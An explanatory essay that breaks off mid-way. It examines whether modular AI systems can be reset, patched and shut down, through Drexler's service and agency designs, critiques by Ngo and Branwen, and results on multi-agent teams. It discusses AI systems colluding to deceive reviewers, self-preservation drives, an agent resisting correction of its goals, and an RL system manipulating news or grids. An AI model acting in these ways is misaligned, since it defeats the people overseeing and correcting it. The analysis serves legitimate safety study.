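# Whether modular AI systems can be reset, patched and kept under human control

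## What it means to reset, patch, restrict or switch off an AI system

A modular AI system is made of parts with defined tasks and interfaces, and its operators can replace or stop each part separately. Much ordinary machinery works this way. A mechanic can change a car's brake pads without touching the engine, and an electrician can cut power to one circuit while the rest of the building stays lit. Some researchers argue that developers can build powerful AI in the same way, from components with narrow jobs and no lasting memory, and that people can then correct it or shut it down like other equipment. Critics answer that the components will merge or act together, that a capable system will have reason to resist, or that the people in charge will notice problems too late or hold back from acting.

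Much of this disagreement depends on whether "it" refers to a model or a system. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference on AI safety, defines a model as a program, often created by learning from data, that turns inputs into outputs. It defines a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter, to make something people can use. Switching off a model is different from switching off a system, and different people may be able to do each.

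### The parts of a present-day system

Most current AI systems are built around a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text. Training sets the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone who copies the weights has copied the model. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published the weights. Anyone can download and run it, and the developer cannot recall it.

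The model keeps nothing from one request to the next and works only from what the caller puts into the prompt, as *Phronix* (2026) explains. A running system's *working state* is what it holds for its current task, such as the conversation so far, and a restart erases it unless it has been saved. *Persistent memory* consists of notes or records that a system keeps between tasks, outside its weights. Software can also write these notes. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes a hosted agent service in which a scheduled process reads past sessions and revises the stored memories to improve later runs.

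The harness is the software that calls the model. It turns the model into an agent, a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human oversight. The harness gathers the relevant text and sends it to the model, which returns a proposed next step. The harness then carries out that step with a tool, adds the result to the text, and calls the model again. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of such designs, also assigns state storage and error checking to the harness.

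Tools are the programs through which an agent affects anything else, such as a search engine, a code editor or a bank's payment service. Many require credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give access to an account. If the model writes code, the harness often runs it in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. All of this depends on the chips that do the computing and on their power supply.

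How work is divided between the model and the harness matters a good deal for control. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, gives the example of a model asked to send an email. The model only produces a request, and whether the email is sent depends on the program that holds the email account.

Operators can intervene on any of these parts. A *reset* returns a part or a whole system to an earlier known state, often a *checkpoint*, which is a saved copy of the system at one moment. A *patch* is a change that corrects one fault and should leave the rest of the system as it was. *Access control* means the rules and credentials that decide which data, tools and networks a system can reach. In practice these words cover quite different acts, depending on the part:

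| Part | Reset | Change | Restrict | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Load an earlier version | Train further, or substitute another model | Limit who may copy the file or send requests | Stop serving the model; delete the copies in hand |
| Working state | Start a new session or return to a checkpoint | Edit or shorten the text the model receives | Limit what may enter that text | End the session |
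| Persistent memory | Restore a backup | Correct or delete single entries | Decide which parts may read or write | Disconnect or erase the store |
| Harness | Reinstall a known version | Rewrite its code or instructions | Cap its steps, running time or spending | Stop the process |
| Tools | Rebuild the sandbox or restore default settings | Repair or replace the tool | Allow some actions and block others | Disconnect the tool |
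| Credentials | Issue new keys | Alter what a key opens | Add expiry dates and spending limits | Revoke the keys |
| Chips | Reboot | Update the built-in software | Limit which jobs may run | Take the machines out of service |
| Power supply | Switch off and on again | Move to another source | Cap the draw | Open the breaker |

Restarting an AI system does not always reset it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that records every event of a session in a log outside the harness. When the harness crashes, a new one fetches the log and continues from the last event. This is sensible for a job that takes hours, but it means that an operator who kills only the harness leaves the task ready to resume. To reset the system, the operator has to deal with the log as well.

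Several parties usually share control over shutting down an AI agent. Perez identifies at least six places where someone could halt a running agent and notes who typically controls each. The model's provider can stop the model from answering, and the business using the agent can cut its connections to tools. The server that runs the harness may belong to that business or to a cloud company. Chip makers, regulators, data centres and utilities have whatever control exists over hardware and electricity. Halting the agent at any of these places does not recall messages or payments that have already gone out, and cutting the power may also destroy the logs that would show what happened.

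### A purchasing assistant

A company might build an assistant to buy its office supplies. When an employee asks for forty chairs, a planner divides the work among three workers. One searches suppliers' catalogues, another compares prices and delivery terms, and the third drafts the order. A memory store holds notes on past suppliers. A reviewer checks the draft against the company's purchasing rules, and if the draft passes, a gateway that holds the payment credentials sends the money.

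A diagram of this assistant would have seven boxes. Five of them, the planner, the workers and the reviewer, could be the same language model called with five different sets of instructions. The other two, the memory store and the gateway, are conventional software. Real systems use this pattern on a much larger scale. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents all ran an early version of one Anthropic model and shared a database.

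The company could also combine several models in one product. Anthropic did so when it released Claude Fable 5, according to its *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork*. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, check requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry for potential misuse. When a classifier flags a request, a different model answers. Conversely, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products that use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Product names and boxes on a diagram therefore don't show how many sets of weights are in use.

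Because the parts of the purchasing assistant share weights, some corrections affect only one part while others affect them all. The company can end one worker's session and leave the other parts running, or delete a false note about a supplier from the memory store. But if a worker keeps misreading prices in foreign currencies because of something in the weights, retraining the model to fix the error would also change the planner and the reviewer, unless the company gave the worker its own model. Until someone fixes the error, the reviewer may well misread the same prices.

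### Two senses of modularity

The purchasing assistant is modular in its surrounding software, where engineers deliberately drew the boundaries. Anthropic's agent service shows the benefit of such boundaries. In an early version, the harness, the session record and the sandbox shared one container, a self-contained package of running software. If the container failed, the session was lost, and engineers could not easily tell a bug in the harness from a network fault. Code written by the model also ran next to the credentials, so an attacker who slipped instructions into the model's input could obtain them just by getting the model to read its own environment. Anthropic then separated the three parts so that each could fail or be replaced independently, and put the credentials where the sandbox could not reach them.

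What agents can do increasingly depends on this outer layer. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) traces how developers first treated capability as a property of the weights, then of the prompt, and increasingly of the infrastructure around the model. This seems to make correction easier, since engineers can read and edit a harness far more easily than a network, but parts with clean interfaces can still depend on each other's behaviour. For example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared the limit of the text it could take in, so Anthropic had the harness clear that text from time to time. The next model didn't have this habit, so the clearing became useless even though the interface hadn't changed.

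Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments on groups of the company's own agents. It found that agents can cooperate efficiently when they treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but stumble when they have to deal with one another as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

No one designs the boundaries between functions inside a trained network. Training adjusts the weights together, and a single artificial neuron often contributes to several functions, though the functions may still be separable. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) applied a test from neuroscience called double dissociation to small networks trained on eleven cognitive tasks. In a double dissociation, damage in one place impairs function A but spares B, while damage in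 another place does the opposite. They compared a task that requires responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus with one that requires judging which of two stimuli is stronger.

The result depended on the activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output. In networks that used the softplus function, silencing selected neurons separated the two tasks, with a score of 0.59 on Saha and colleagues' index of dissociation. The same procedure scored 0.00 in networks that used the tanh function. But when the researchers silenced patterns of activity that ran across many neurons, the tanh networks scored 0.47. So these networks had also separated the tasks, in a way that inspecting single neurons could not reveal. The researchers also report that grammar and meaning occupy separable patterns in language models, although the same neurons take part in both.

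These findings weaken the claim that trained networks have no internal modules, but they don't yet give engineers a part they can remove. The researchers chose two functions in advance, searched for a way to tell them apart, and left everything else the network does in a remainder. Separating grammar from meaning is also much easier to specify than separating "deals honestly with suppliers" from the rest of a purchasing model's behaviour. *Position* (2026), a paper on treating weights as a kind of data, similarly reports that work on editing and merging models ties some skills to localised sets of weights, but that the boundaries between modules are neither smooth nor compact in the raw weights.

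### The four steps of a stop

Suppose one of the assistant's workers starts drafting small orders to a fraudulent supplier, and the reviewer lets them through. To stop this, people have to notice the fault, locate what is running, decide to act, and cut it off. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give a similar sequence of detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening, and add that people must be able to trace the danger to components they can reach. If any step fails, the attempt to stop the system fails. If each step worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, the sequence would work about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

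A problem is hard to notice when each order looks reasonable. In one of the scenarios in Perez, an ordinary assistant drifts from its task one sensible step at a time. No single step seems to warrant a halt, and the problem shows only when the steps are considered together.

The company should be able to locate the purchasing assistant easily, since it knows which account and servers the assistant uses. If a system has escaped its operators, locating it may be the hardest part of stopping it. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, put finding the physical hardware at the top of their list of emergency measures. They consider shutdown technically relatively straightforward if the system is confined to data centres, but they are unsure that anyone could shut down a system that has spread widely across personal computers.

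People may not press a stop button even when it is beside a visible danger. Perez describes a man who fell on an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026 when his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. A company has more to weigh than those riders did, because halting the assistant holds up every other purchase. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation may keep the legal authority and the physical means to stop a system but have no workable way to manage without it.

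Cutting off access also has limits. If the company revokes the gateway's payment credentials, no more money leaves through the gateway, but orders that suppliers have already accepted still stand. An agent that loses one tool may also retry it or find another. For these reasons, Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between stopping a component and stopping the process it is part of.

Some safeguards skip part of the chain. For example, a spending cap in the gateway blocks an oversized payment even if nobody has noticed anything wrong. Such limits help only with dangers that someone foresaw when setting them. A run of small fraudulent orders could stay under the cap.

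### Design, acceptance and outside force

Some people who want AI to remain correctable rely on control by design. The engineer K. Eric Drexler, for example, proposes dividing planning, choice, execution and review among separate AI systems and people. Others rely on the system's own *corrigibility*, the property of not resisting correction or shutdown by the people in charge. Their worry comes from *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that very different final goals give an agent the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation.

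Control by outside force does not depend on the system's cooperation. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) takes as its model industrial emergency stops, where the power to halt a machine lies outside the machine. Cutting the electricity is the clearest example for AI. Some researchers would add an operating licence, a signed permission that expires. Without a valid licence, a chip would not run or would run more slowly.

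The boundaries between these approaches depend partly on where one draws the edge of the system. Song and colleagues make this point about an external filter that blocks dangerous questions, which can be classified as either a feature of the system or a control on it. The purchasing assistant's reviewer can also be classified either way.

For all of these interventions, Perez also argues that a model's output takes effect only through the program that runs it. That program is conventional software, so people can stop it by revoking a credential or cutting a connection, whatever the model writes. This holds as long as the system cannot reach the controls, so Perez wants every method of stopping it to rely on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or bypass. Whether such controls exist depends heavily on how capable the agent is.

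Song and colleagues offer a rough scale of capability. It runs from narrow intelligence, such as skill at chess, through artificial general intelligence, which does most cognitive work as well as humans, to artificial superintelligence, which does any cognitive work far better than they can. Almost everyone agrees that a company can switch off a purchasing assistant. People disagree about how far up the scale humans could still reset, patch, restrict and stop an AI system through design, acceptance, outside force or some combination of these.

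## The case that AI built from separate parts stays correctable

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, calls K. Eric Drexler one of the godfathers of nanotechnology. For more than a decade, Drexler has also argued that people can use extremely capable AI without creating a single powerful agent that they then have to control. In 2015 he wanted to limit what each part of an AI system knows. By 2023 he would let any part be as capable as its makers liked, and he relied instead on limiting the tasks, time and resources each part receives.

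### Training specialists from an empty start

*MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) deliberately assumes a difficult situation in which AI systems can rapidly improve other AI systems and nobody understands what goes on inside them. Commercial and other pressures ensure that people will use these systems anyway, although no one has solved the problem of controlling a superintelligent agent. Drexler asks what researchers could safely do in the meantime, and proposes a procedure for turning one opaque, capable system into a set of specialists whose contents people know.

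The procedure rests on an operation that he writes roughly like this:

Improve(base AI, object AI, metric) → new AI

The base AI rewrites the object AI, and the metric determines what counts as an improvement. If the metric is "smarter", repeating the operation produces the runaway growth that many people fear. Drexler instead uses minimum description length (MDL), which rewards the shortest specification of a system that can still pass a set of tests. The tests measure how well the system learns after suitable teaching. The result should be a very good learner that knows very little. Drexler calls this step distillation.

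Distillation removes knowledge because knowledge takes up space and teachers can easily supply it later. Infants, for example, can learn any language without knowing a word of it at first. The distilled system could not guess what it had lost, because it could not deduce from logic or mathematics whether its users speak English or Chicomuceltec, an extinct Mayan language. It could not deduce history or most of biology either.

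Drexler expects distillation to remove plans as well, because a specific plan for acting in the world has to contain facts about the world, and those facts don't help a system pass tests of general learning. A scheming system might hide its plan inside structures that the tests require, but Drexler replies that the distilling process could replace those structures with new ones that serve the same function, without anyone having to understand the originals.

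This reply works only if the system doing the distilling is not scheming. Drexler therefore assumes that the ability to improve AI arrives before the ability to act as a dangerous agent, or that developers can produce that order by returning to an early checkpoint and redeveloping the system. Much of the procedure's safety depends on this assumption, and he offers no experiment to support it.

Developers next make several copies of the empty learner and teach each one general study skills, then a single specialty. They keep a record of everything they teach, which Drexler calls knowledge metering. A specialist in hypersonic aircraft, for example, would learn about structures, heat and airflow but nothing about language or politics. A capable learner may still work out things that nobody taught it, and Drexler concedes that the extent of such inference may be extremely hard to judge when the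 teaching material includes informal knowledge of the world. Developers can reduce the problem by distilling each specialist again after its lessons. This removes whatever its job does not require, which can include the ability to learn.

A specialist could also learn from the tasks it is given. A long series of aircraft orders might gradually reveal a good deal about the customers, even to a specialist that had never learned what a customer is. Drexler would therefore have operators reset the specialist to the same checkpoint before every task, so that nothing it picked up during one job would reach the next. Resets also appeal to engineers for ordinary reasons, because a system that always starts in the same state behaves more consistently and is easier to debug.

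Some jobs do benefit from accumulated experience. For these, Drexler would allow a catalogue of finished results in a standard form, such as theorems or circuit designs. This narrow kind of persistent memory keeps what the specialists have produced and leaves out the rest of what happened while they worked.

Finally, developers combine the specialists. Drexler sketches an engineering service in which one component talks and draws with the client and another turns the conversation into a formal specification. Other components generate designs and test them in simulation, and a curator stores the good ones in a catalogue. The component that deals with people does no engineering, and the engineering components receive physical descriptions instead of dealing with people.

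Developers have since moved away from some of this. A large language model is deployed with a great deal of general knowledge, which makes it almost the opposite of an empty learner. Restarting from a checkpoint fits current systems much better, since language models start each request afresh by default.

### General ability from many services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, turned these techniques into a broader account of where AI might go, called Comprehensive AI Services. A service is a task that a system performs for someone, such as translating a document or designing a bridge. On this account, a collection of services would be generally intelligent if it could do any task, including developing new services when people ask for them, even if no single system could do them all.

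Drexler thinks AI progress can accelerate without the agent in the familiar superintelligence story, which rewrites itself, becomes smarter, and uses its new ability to rewrite itself again. AI will gradually automate human tasks, including those that make up AI research. At each stage, development systems produce new systems, which people can test before releasing them. A released system, such as a translator, does not need to contain the machinery for building translators.

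Self-driving cars show how this separation helps with correction. The manufacturer can collect experience from the whole fleet, train new software centrally, test it, and send it to every car. If the manufacturer promptly fixes the cause of each new error, any particular car in a fleet of N has at most about a 1 in N chance of encountering a given error, or 0.01% for a fleet of 10,000.

Drexler also argues that a unified, self-modifying agent would offer little that the services could not, because it would still need to do the same research, design and testing, only inside one opaque system. The AI researcher Richard Ngo and the essayist Gwern Branwen both dispute this claim about engineering and economics.

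In the 2019 report, Drexler also relaxes the earlier limits on knowledge. To translate well, a system may need to know about chemistry, sport and human motives, but its job ends when the translation is finished. Drexler concludes that a narrow task can keep a system's behaviour narrow even if its knowledge is broad. How widely this argument applies depends on how many other tasks are like translation in this respect, which he leaves open. Running a company, for instance, has no obvious end point.

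### Plans that people can turn down

In 2023 Drexler responded to the rise of large language models with what he calls the Open Agency Model. He observes that these models can produce many different outputs from one prompt and that users discard most of them. One of those outputs can be a plan, a document that people may adopt, amend or throw away, and no system has to be committed to carrying it out.

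Drexler, in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), divides the work of a large project into four roles:

- Generative models compete to propose plans and criticise each other's proposals.
- People choose a plan, with advice from AI systems that compete to find problems in it.
- Specialised agents carry out the plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule.
- Other AI systems monitor the results and report to people, who can then change the plan.

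This is Drexler's agency architecture, which he models on human organisations. In his January 2026 synthesis, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he points out that people have sent spacecraft to the Moon although no single person understood everything involved and no unified agent controlled the whole project. He treats intelligence as a resource that such an organisation can use in every role, rather than as an entity with goals of its own.

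An agency is meant to be easier to correct because its planning model receives its goal in a prompt, which people can rewrite. A single agent with a built-in goal might defend that goal against anyone who tried to change it. Drexler adds that sensible plans already include ways to revise them. He therefore thinks the problem of corrigibility does not arise in a well-organised agency, or at least not in its usual form.

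The Open Agency Model describes roles without specifying which systems fill them. Drexler stresses that, although the labour is divided, large and arbitrarily capable models could fill any or all of the roles. This makes the proposal much easier to apply to current AI. It also removes a safeguard from the 2015 version, in which the aircraft designer could not have plotted against its customers because it had no information that they existed.

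### Which premises are empirical

Drexler's argument has four main premises: bounded tasks give a system no reason to seek power or survival, frozen models do not change themselves, people can read and reject plans, and competing reviewers make collusion difficult. If all four hold, people can trust the results of the whole system without trusting each part.

The premise about bounded tasks is a reply to instrumental convergence. Drexler recalls the computer scientist Marvin Minsky remarking around 1990 that a machine trying to play the best possible chess might have reason to turn all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. Drexler accepts this reasoning for goals without limits. But he also accepts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, and this implies that a highly intelligent system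 can have a small goal. A system that only has to translate one sentence gains nothing from acquiring a data centre or from existing next year. Developers who optimise it for speed and cost will tend to remove any effort it puts into such things.

This conditional claim is persuasive, with one qualification. A system that has to finish a job by Friday has no reason to keep running into next month, but it might still have a reason to avoid interruption on Thursday. Whether trained systems have such limited aims is an empirical question. In *The Resource Frame*, revised in January 2026, Drexler argues that they do not acquire a basic survival drive by default, because training rewards performance on tasks, not the system's persistence. He lists several ways self-preserving behaviour can still appear. Language models learn from text by people who value their own survival, and developers may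 build systems that maintain goals over long periods. He regards these as risks that depend on particular choices, a weaker and more defensible position than saying that AI systems have no such tendencies.

The premise about frozen models is almost true by definition for the weights, which stay the same if nothing updates them after training. The system around the model can still change, as when software revises the stored memories of Anthropic's hosted agents. Finding out whether a whole product is frozen therefore requires inspecting every place where it keeps information.

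Whether people can usefully read plans is also an empirical question. Drexler argues that a plan must be intelligible to the components that carry it out, so it cannot remain a pattern of activity inside a network. He says that people will also be able to interpret plans, with caveats, and that they can reject a badly explained one. But a clear plan may still omit what matters, and reviewers can miss a gradual drift like the one Perez describes.

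Drexler treats collusion as a problem in elementary game theory. Several AI systems that would each deceive people if they could get away with it would have to coordinate, and a single honest or rival critic may expose them. He therefore recommends using many different systems with opposed objectives, giving them few ways to communicate, and having each make one-off decisions without memory of earlier rounds. Under these conditions, adding more untrustworthy systems could make the whole more reliable.

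He also considers a worst case in which superintelligent systems infer one another's existence from very little evidence and cooperate without communicating. He replies that such systems would also infer that other, quite different systems were acting as judges and competitors, and would therefore recognise that deception was risky or unworkable.

The benefit of adding reviewers depends on how differently they fail. Suppose each of two reviewers misses one bad plan in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one bad plan in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). If they make exactly the same mistakes, both will still miss one in ten. Drexler himself raised this issue in 2015, when he asked which safety measures can be treated as independent, so that their failure rates can be multiplied, and which share a way of failing. Only tests on actual systems can show which measures belong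 in each group.

### The purchasing assistant, reorganised

The office purchasing assistant already has some of Drexler's structure, with its planner, workers and reviewer. Drexler gives a similar small-scale example, a travel planner that proposes options, advises on the choice and then performs the bounded task of making reservations.

Under his design, an employee's request for forty chairs would go to several planning models, perhaps from different developers. One might propose a single large order and another a mix of new and refurbished chairs. Critics would look for hidden delivery charges or unfamiliar suppliers, and a person in the office would choose a plan. A worker would then receive permission to spend up to a fixed amount with a named supplier by a certain date. A separate monitor would compare invoices with deliveries. When the order was complete, the company would end the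 session and start the next request from the same checkpoint.

This would help with the fraudulent supplier. A faulty worker could place an order with that supplier only if a person had approved a plan naming it, and a restart would clear any mistaken belief the worker had formed during the session. If the company decided to stop buying chairs altogether, it would not issue another task. The worker's assignment would give it no goal involving later orders.

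How well the design prevents collusion depends on details that a diagram may not show. The conditions below come from Drexler's 2025 list. The last column applies them to the original assistant, in which one language model fills five roles.

| Condition | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if | Original purchasing assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few have to take part | Many have to take part | Easier: one worker and one reviewer are enough |
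| Effect of a refusal | The scheme can succeed anyway | One refusal defeats it | Harder: the reviewer can block an order |
| Similarity | They share a history and objectives | Their training and objectives differ | Easier: both use the same weights |
| Communication | Any system can reach any other | Information moves through a few channels | Depends on who can write to the memory store |
| Repetition | They interact repeatedly and see each other's actions | Each decision stands alone | Harder only if every order starts afresh |
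| Shared knowledge | All know how the arrangement works | Each knows only what its job requires | Depends on the instructions each role receives |

The company could improve its position by buying its reviewer from a different developer and restricting access to the memory store, but both measures cost money. Having people choose between plans also costs money, and an employee who has to compare three plans for every box of pens may soon start approving the top one. Drexler mainly has in mind large projects, such as building a factory or developing a drug, where careful review costs little compared with the stakes. The company would probably let software make routine purchases below some spending limit, and people would then no longer see most of the plans.

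### Fixed costs and missing drives

In his 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, Yann LeCun proposes a different kind of separation. His agent has several modules, including a world model that predicts the results of possible actions and an actor that searches for actions that will keep a cost low. Part of the module that computes this cost is trainable, but engineers hard-wire its core, the intrinsic cost, so the agent's learning cannot alter it.

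LeCun's design protects against drift because the intrinsic cost module is fixed, so the agent cannot gradually teach itself to want something else. Although both designs are modular, LeCun's is a single agent that plans and acts with lasting objectives, which Drexler wants to avoid. If the engineers write the intrinsic cost badly, learning won't repair it, so they have to replace the module. An agent that foresaw the replacement might predict that it would lead to higher costs, as measured by its current module. The engineers therefore know which module to correct, but whether the agent would accept the correction depends on what the costs are.

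The neuroscientist and computer designer Jeff Hawkins is closer to Drexler on motives. In his book *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he distinguishes the neocortex, which learns a model of the world, from older parts of the brain that supply drives such as hunger and fear. He argues that engineers can reproduce the neocortex without the older parts, and that an intelligent machine will not care about its survival unless someone designs it to.

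The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reach a similar conclusion from an evolutionary argument in *The Selfish Machine*. They respond to Dan Hendrycks, who argues that natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance. Boudry and Friederich think AI development looks more like the breeding of domestic animals, since people decide which systems to keep and copy. Boudry explains in Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* that this would change if people let AI systems evolve through blind natural selection.

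Drexler uses the same comparison with domestic animals, but he is more cautious than Hawkins about today's models. A model built on the principles of the neocortex might have no fear, but a language model has been trained on many accounts of fearful people and can imitate them. Imitated self-preservation could cause trouble if the system had access to the right tools. Drexler hopes such a learned pattern will be easier to change than an instinct.

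### Safe parts in a risky system

Drexler does not claim that modularity guarantees safety. In 2015 he warned that people could combine specialist systems into a whole with effectively unconstrained superintelligent abilities, even if each specialist was safe alone. He noted that designing a circuit and planning a strategy both involve breaking a problem into means and ends, so a system could follow his template for safe engineering in every formal respect and still be dangerous.

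He repeats the warning in terms of agents in his 2019 report. Interacting services may develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and no clear line separates a safe set of services from an unsafe agent. He gives the example of a system trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Suppose someone connects it to the internet and to other AI services and rewards it for the money that arrives in certain accounts. It might learn to raise the value of a bet against a company by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid, even though each service it called on could be doing its ordinary job.

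Tests of individual parts are therefore not enough. The company that owns the purchasing assistant might check that its search worker, memory store and payment gateway all behave well. If it then connected them to a new price-negotiation service and rewarded the whole system for savings, it would have a different system, and the earlier checks would provide little evidence of how that system behaves. Someone would have to examine the whole system again whenever the company changed the connections or the objective.

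Drexler also expects that people will eventually build unified, self-modifying agents unless others actively prevent it, because many researchers want to and advanced AI services would make it easier. So in his 2026 account of agency architectures, he promises only to reduce risk, not to eliminate it. He argues that he needs to show only that some highly capable designs stay steerable, whereas anyone who thinks that capability itself produces dangerous agents has to show that no such design exists. This division of the burden of proof is fair if the question is whether people could build correctable AI, but it does not establish that companies will choose those designs or keep the parts separate once joining them becomes profitable.

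## The case that the parts will not stay separate

The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed AI services with Drexler several times before publishing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He was sympathetic to the idea that services could take over most difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system, and he considered a superintelligence made of services much less likely to cause a catastrophe than a unified agent. But he doubted that people could keep the services separate and still compete. He argued that more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something as good as a unified agent.

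### Tasks that do not divide neatly

Ngo used his own essay as an example. To write it, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind. That impression came from conversations, reading and years of background knowledge, and it kept changing as he wrote. He could not see how one service would hold this understanding and pass it to a separate essay-writing service.

Ngo does not deny that advanced AI will have modules, but he objects to requiring that people specify, or even understand, what each module does and how it connects to the rest, because training often finds better arrangements than engineers can design. He adds that if any useful piece of computation counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would be one, and the services together would make up the sort of agent that worries people.

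Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested when dividing work among agents helps. They compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations across six sets of tasks, giving every configuration the same tools and computing budget. In financial analysis, where agents can look into separate questions at once, teams with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. In a planning game where each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. A single agent can see the whole history, whereas team members have to compress what they know into messages and use part of their computing budget to do so.

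The case for splitting work may also weaken as models improve. Where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time, adding agents tended to make the results worse. This threshold is rough, since the statistical model behind it explains only about 37% of the variation in performance. However, Kim and colleagues also found support for one of Drexler's roles. Errors multiplied about 17-fold in teams without any checking, and about fourfold in teams whose work a central coordinator checked.

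If every role in a team uses the same model, a company can often replace the team with a single copy of that model. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) shows that one copy can play all the roles in a single conversation, switching instructions for each role, and produce the same range of transcripts as separate copies would. This is often cheaper. However, the proof assumes that every role sees the same history. Drexler wants some roles to see less than others, so a company that merged the roles to save money would lose that protection.

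Merging has its own limits. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) also reports large savings from replacing a team with one agent and a library of skills. But the agent became unreliable at choosing a skill once the library grew past a certain size, particularly when some skills were easy to confuse. Sorting the skills into a hierarchy restored some of the structure that merging had removed, and this helped.

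Developers therefore still have good reasons to divide work, but AI systems increasingly decide how to divide it. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that roles written by engineers would give way to models trained to create and coordinate their own helpers. It also judged that most economically relevant tasks can be split up. The article thus supports Drexler's view that work can be divided and Ngo's view that AI systems will decide how.

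The Chinese company Moonshot AI released a system of this kind a few months later. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes a model that splits a complex task into sub-problems and works on them at the same time. According to Kimi's announcement, the model can direct up to 100 sub-agents through 1,500 coordinated steps, without predefined roles. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports that the next version, K2.6, raised these figures to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps.

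Anthropic gave 45 agents identical prompts to look for security flaws in 15 software projects, and a forum where they could coordinate. Without any special instruction, the agents divided the work, built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. When other groups of agents built a computer game, it made little difference whether the prompt assigned them to teams or appointed one of them chief executive.

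These systems have many parts, but nobody can list them in advance. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of models that direct other agents, defines an agent swarm partly as a system in which the coordinating agent creates each sub-agent during the run and gives it a role, a model, a set of tools and some context. People can read those assignments afterwards and can still end one sub-agent's session, but they can't approve the design beforehand, as the company could with the seven boxes of its purchasing assistant.

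### Speed, memory and competition

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* criticises the proposal to build "tool AIs", which only give information and leave every action to people. Branwen argues that users will pay for AI systems that act for themselves because these will be cheaper and faster than tools, and that they will also become more intelligent.

The argument about speed rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that implies the slowest step limits the whole process. Suppose software takes ten minutes to prepare an office order and an employee takes ten minutes to approve it. Even infinitely fast software could only halve the total time. As the software improves, the employee accounts for a growing share of the delay, and the company gains more by removing the approval step.

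The employee may also stop contributing much. Branwen gives the example of "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, were increasingly deciding games. Someone who approves plans all day may likewise become less able to judge them.

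Branwen's claim about intelligence is that a system will usually learn more from the same resources if it can choose which data to study, how long to think about a question, and when to consult a database or its own notes. He also offers a short proof that an agent can do whatever a tool can do, and sometimes more, because it can always decline to act. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when acting is unhelpful. It also concerns only performance, and a buyer might accept slightly worse performance from a system that is easier to correct.

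Drexler's agency is harder to argue against than a tool AI, because it includes agents that carry out plans. Branwen's argument mostly casts doubt on whether its restrictions would last, such as having humans choose between plans and having systems work without memory of earlier jobs. Ngo also expects those restrictions to weaken. He argues that a company will remove its chief executive from the process if the executive can't improve on an AI system's advice. The company might then combine its narrow systems into one and give that system an unlimited goal, such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous.

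Use of agents has grown much as Branwen expected. Anthropic reports that on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, the proportion of projects with activity by coding agents more than doubled between late 2025 and its 2026 study. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a manager at the Japanese company Rakuten describes handing more work to agents with each new model, though this is a customer story and not a neutral source. A developer guide from Noqta describes Claude Fable 5 working in sessions that last several days and keeping notes in files between sessions.

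Two observations count against the simple view that the parts will merge. First, Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) advises developers to begin with the simplest pattern that could work, and reports that teams have picked elaborate ones because they sounded sophisticated. So developers sometimes add parts because they are fashionable, and removing those parts may not make the system less safe. Second, an agent that writes notes for itself is still very different from Branwen's agent that learns as a whole. The notes sit in files that people can inspect or delete, while the model's weights usually stay fixed after release.

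The systems of 2026 are dividing work among more parts, but those parts are becoming less separate. A single job may involve hundreds of model calls and dozens of agents, yet the agents often run on one general model, share a memory and work for days on a broad instruction. The same technology could produce the small specialists Drexler describes, which retain little between tasks, but buyers mostly favor more general, longer-running agents.

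### An aim that no part has

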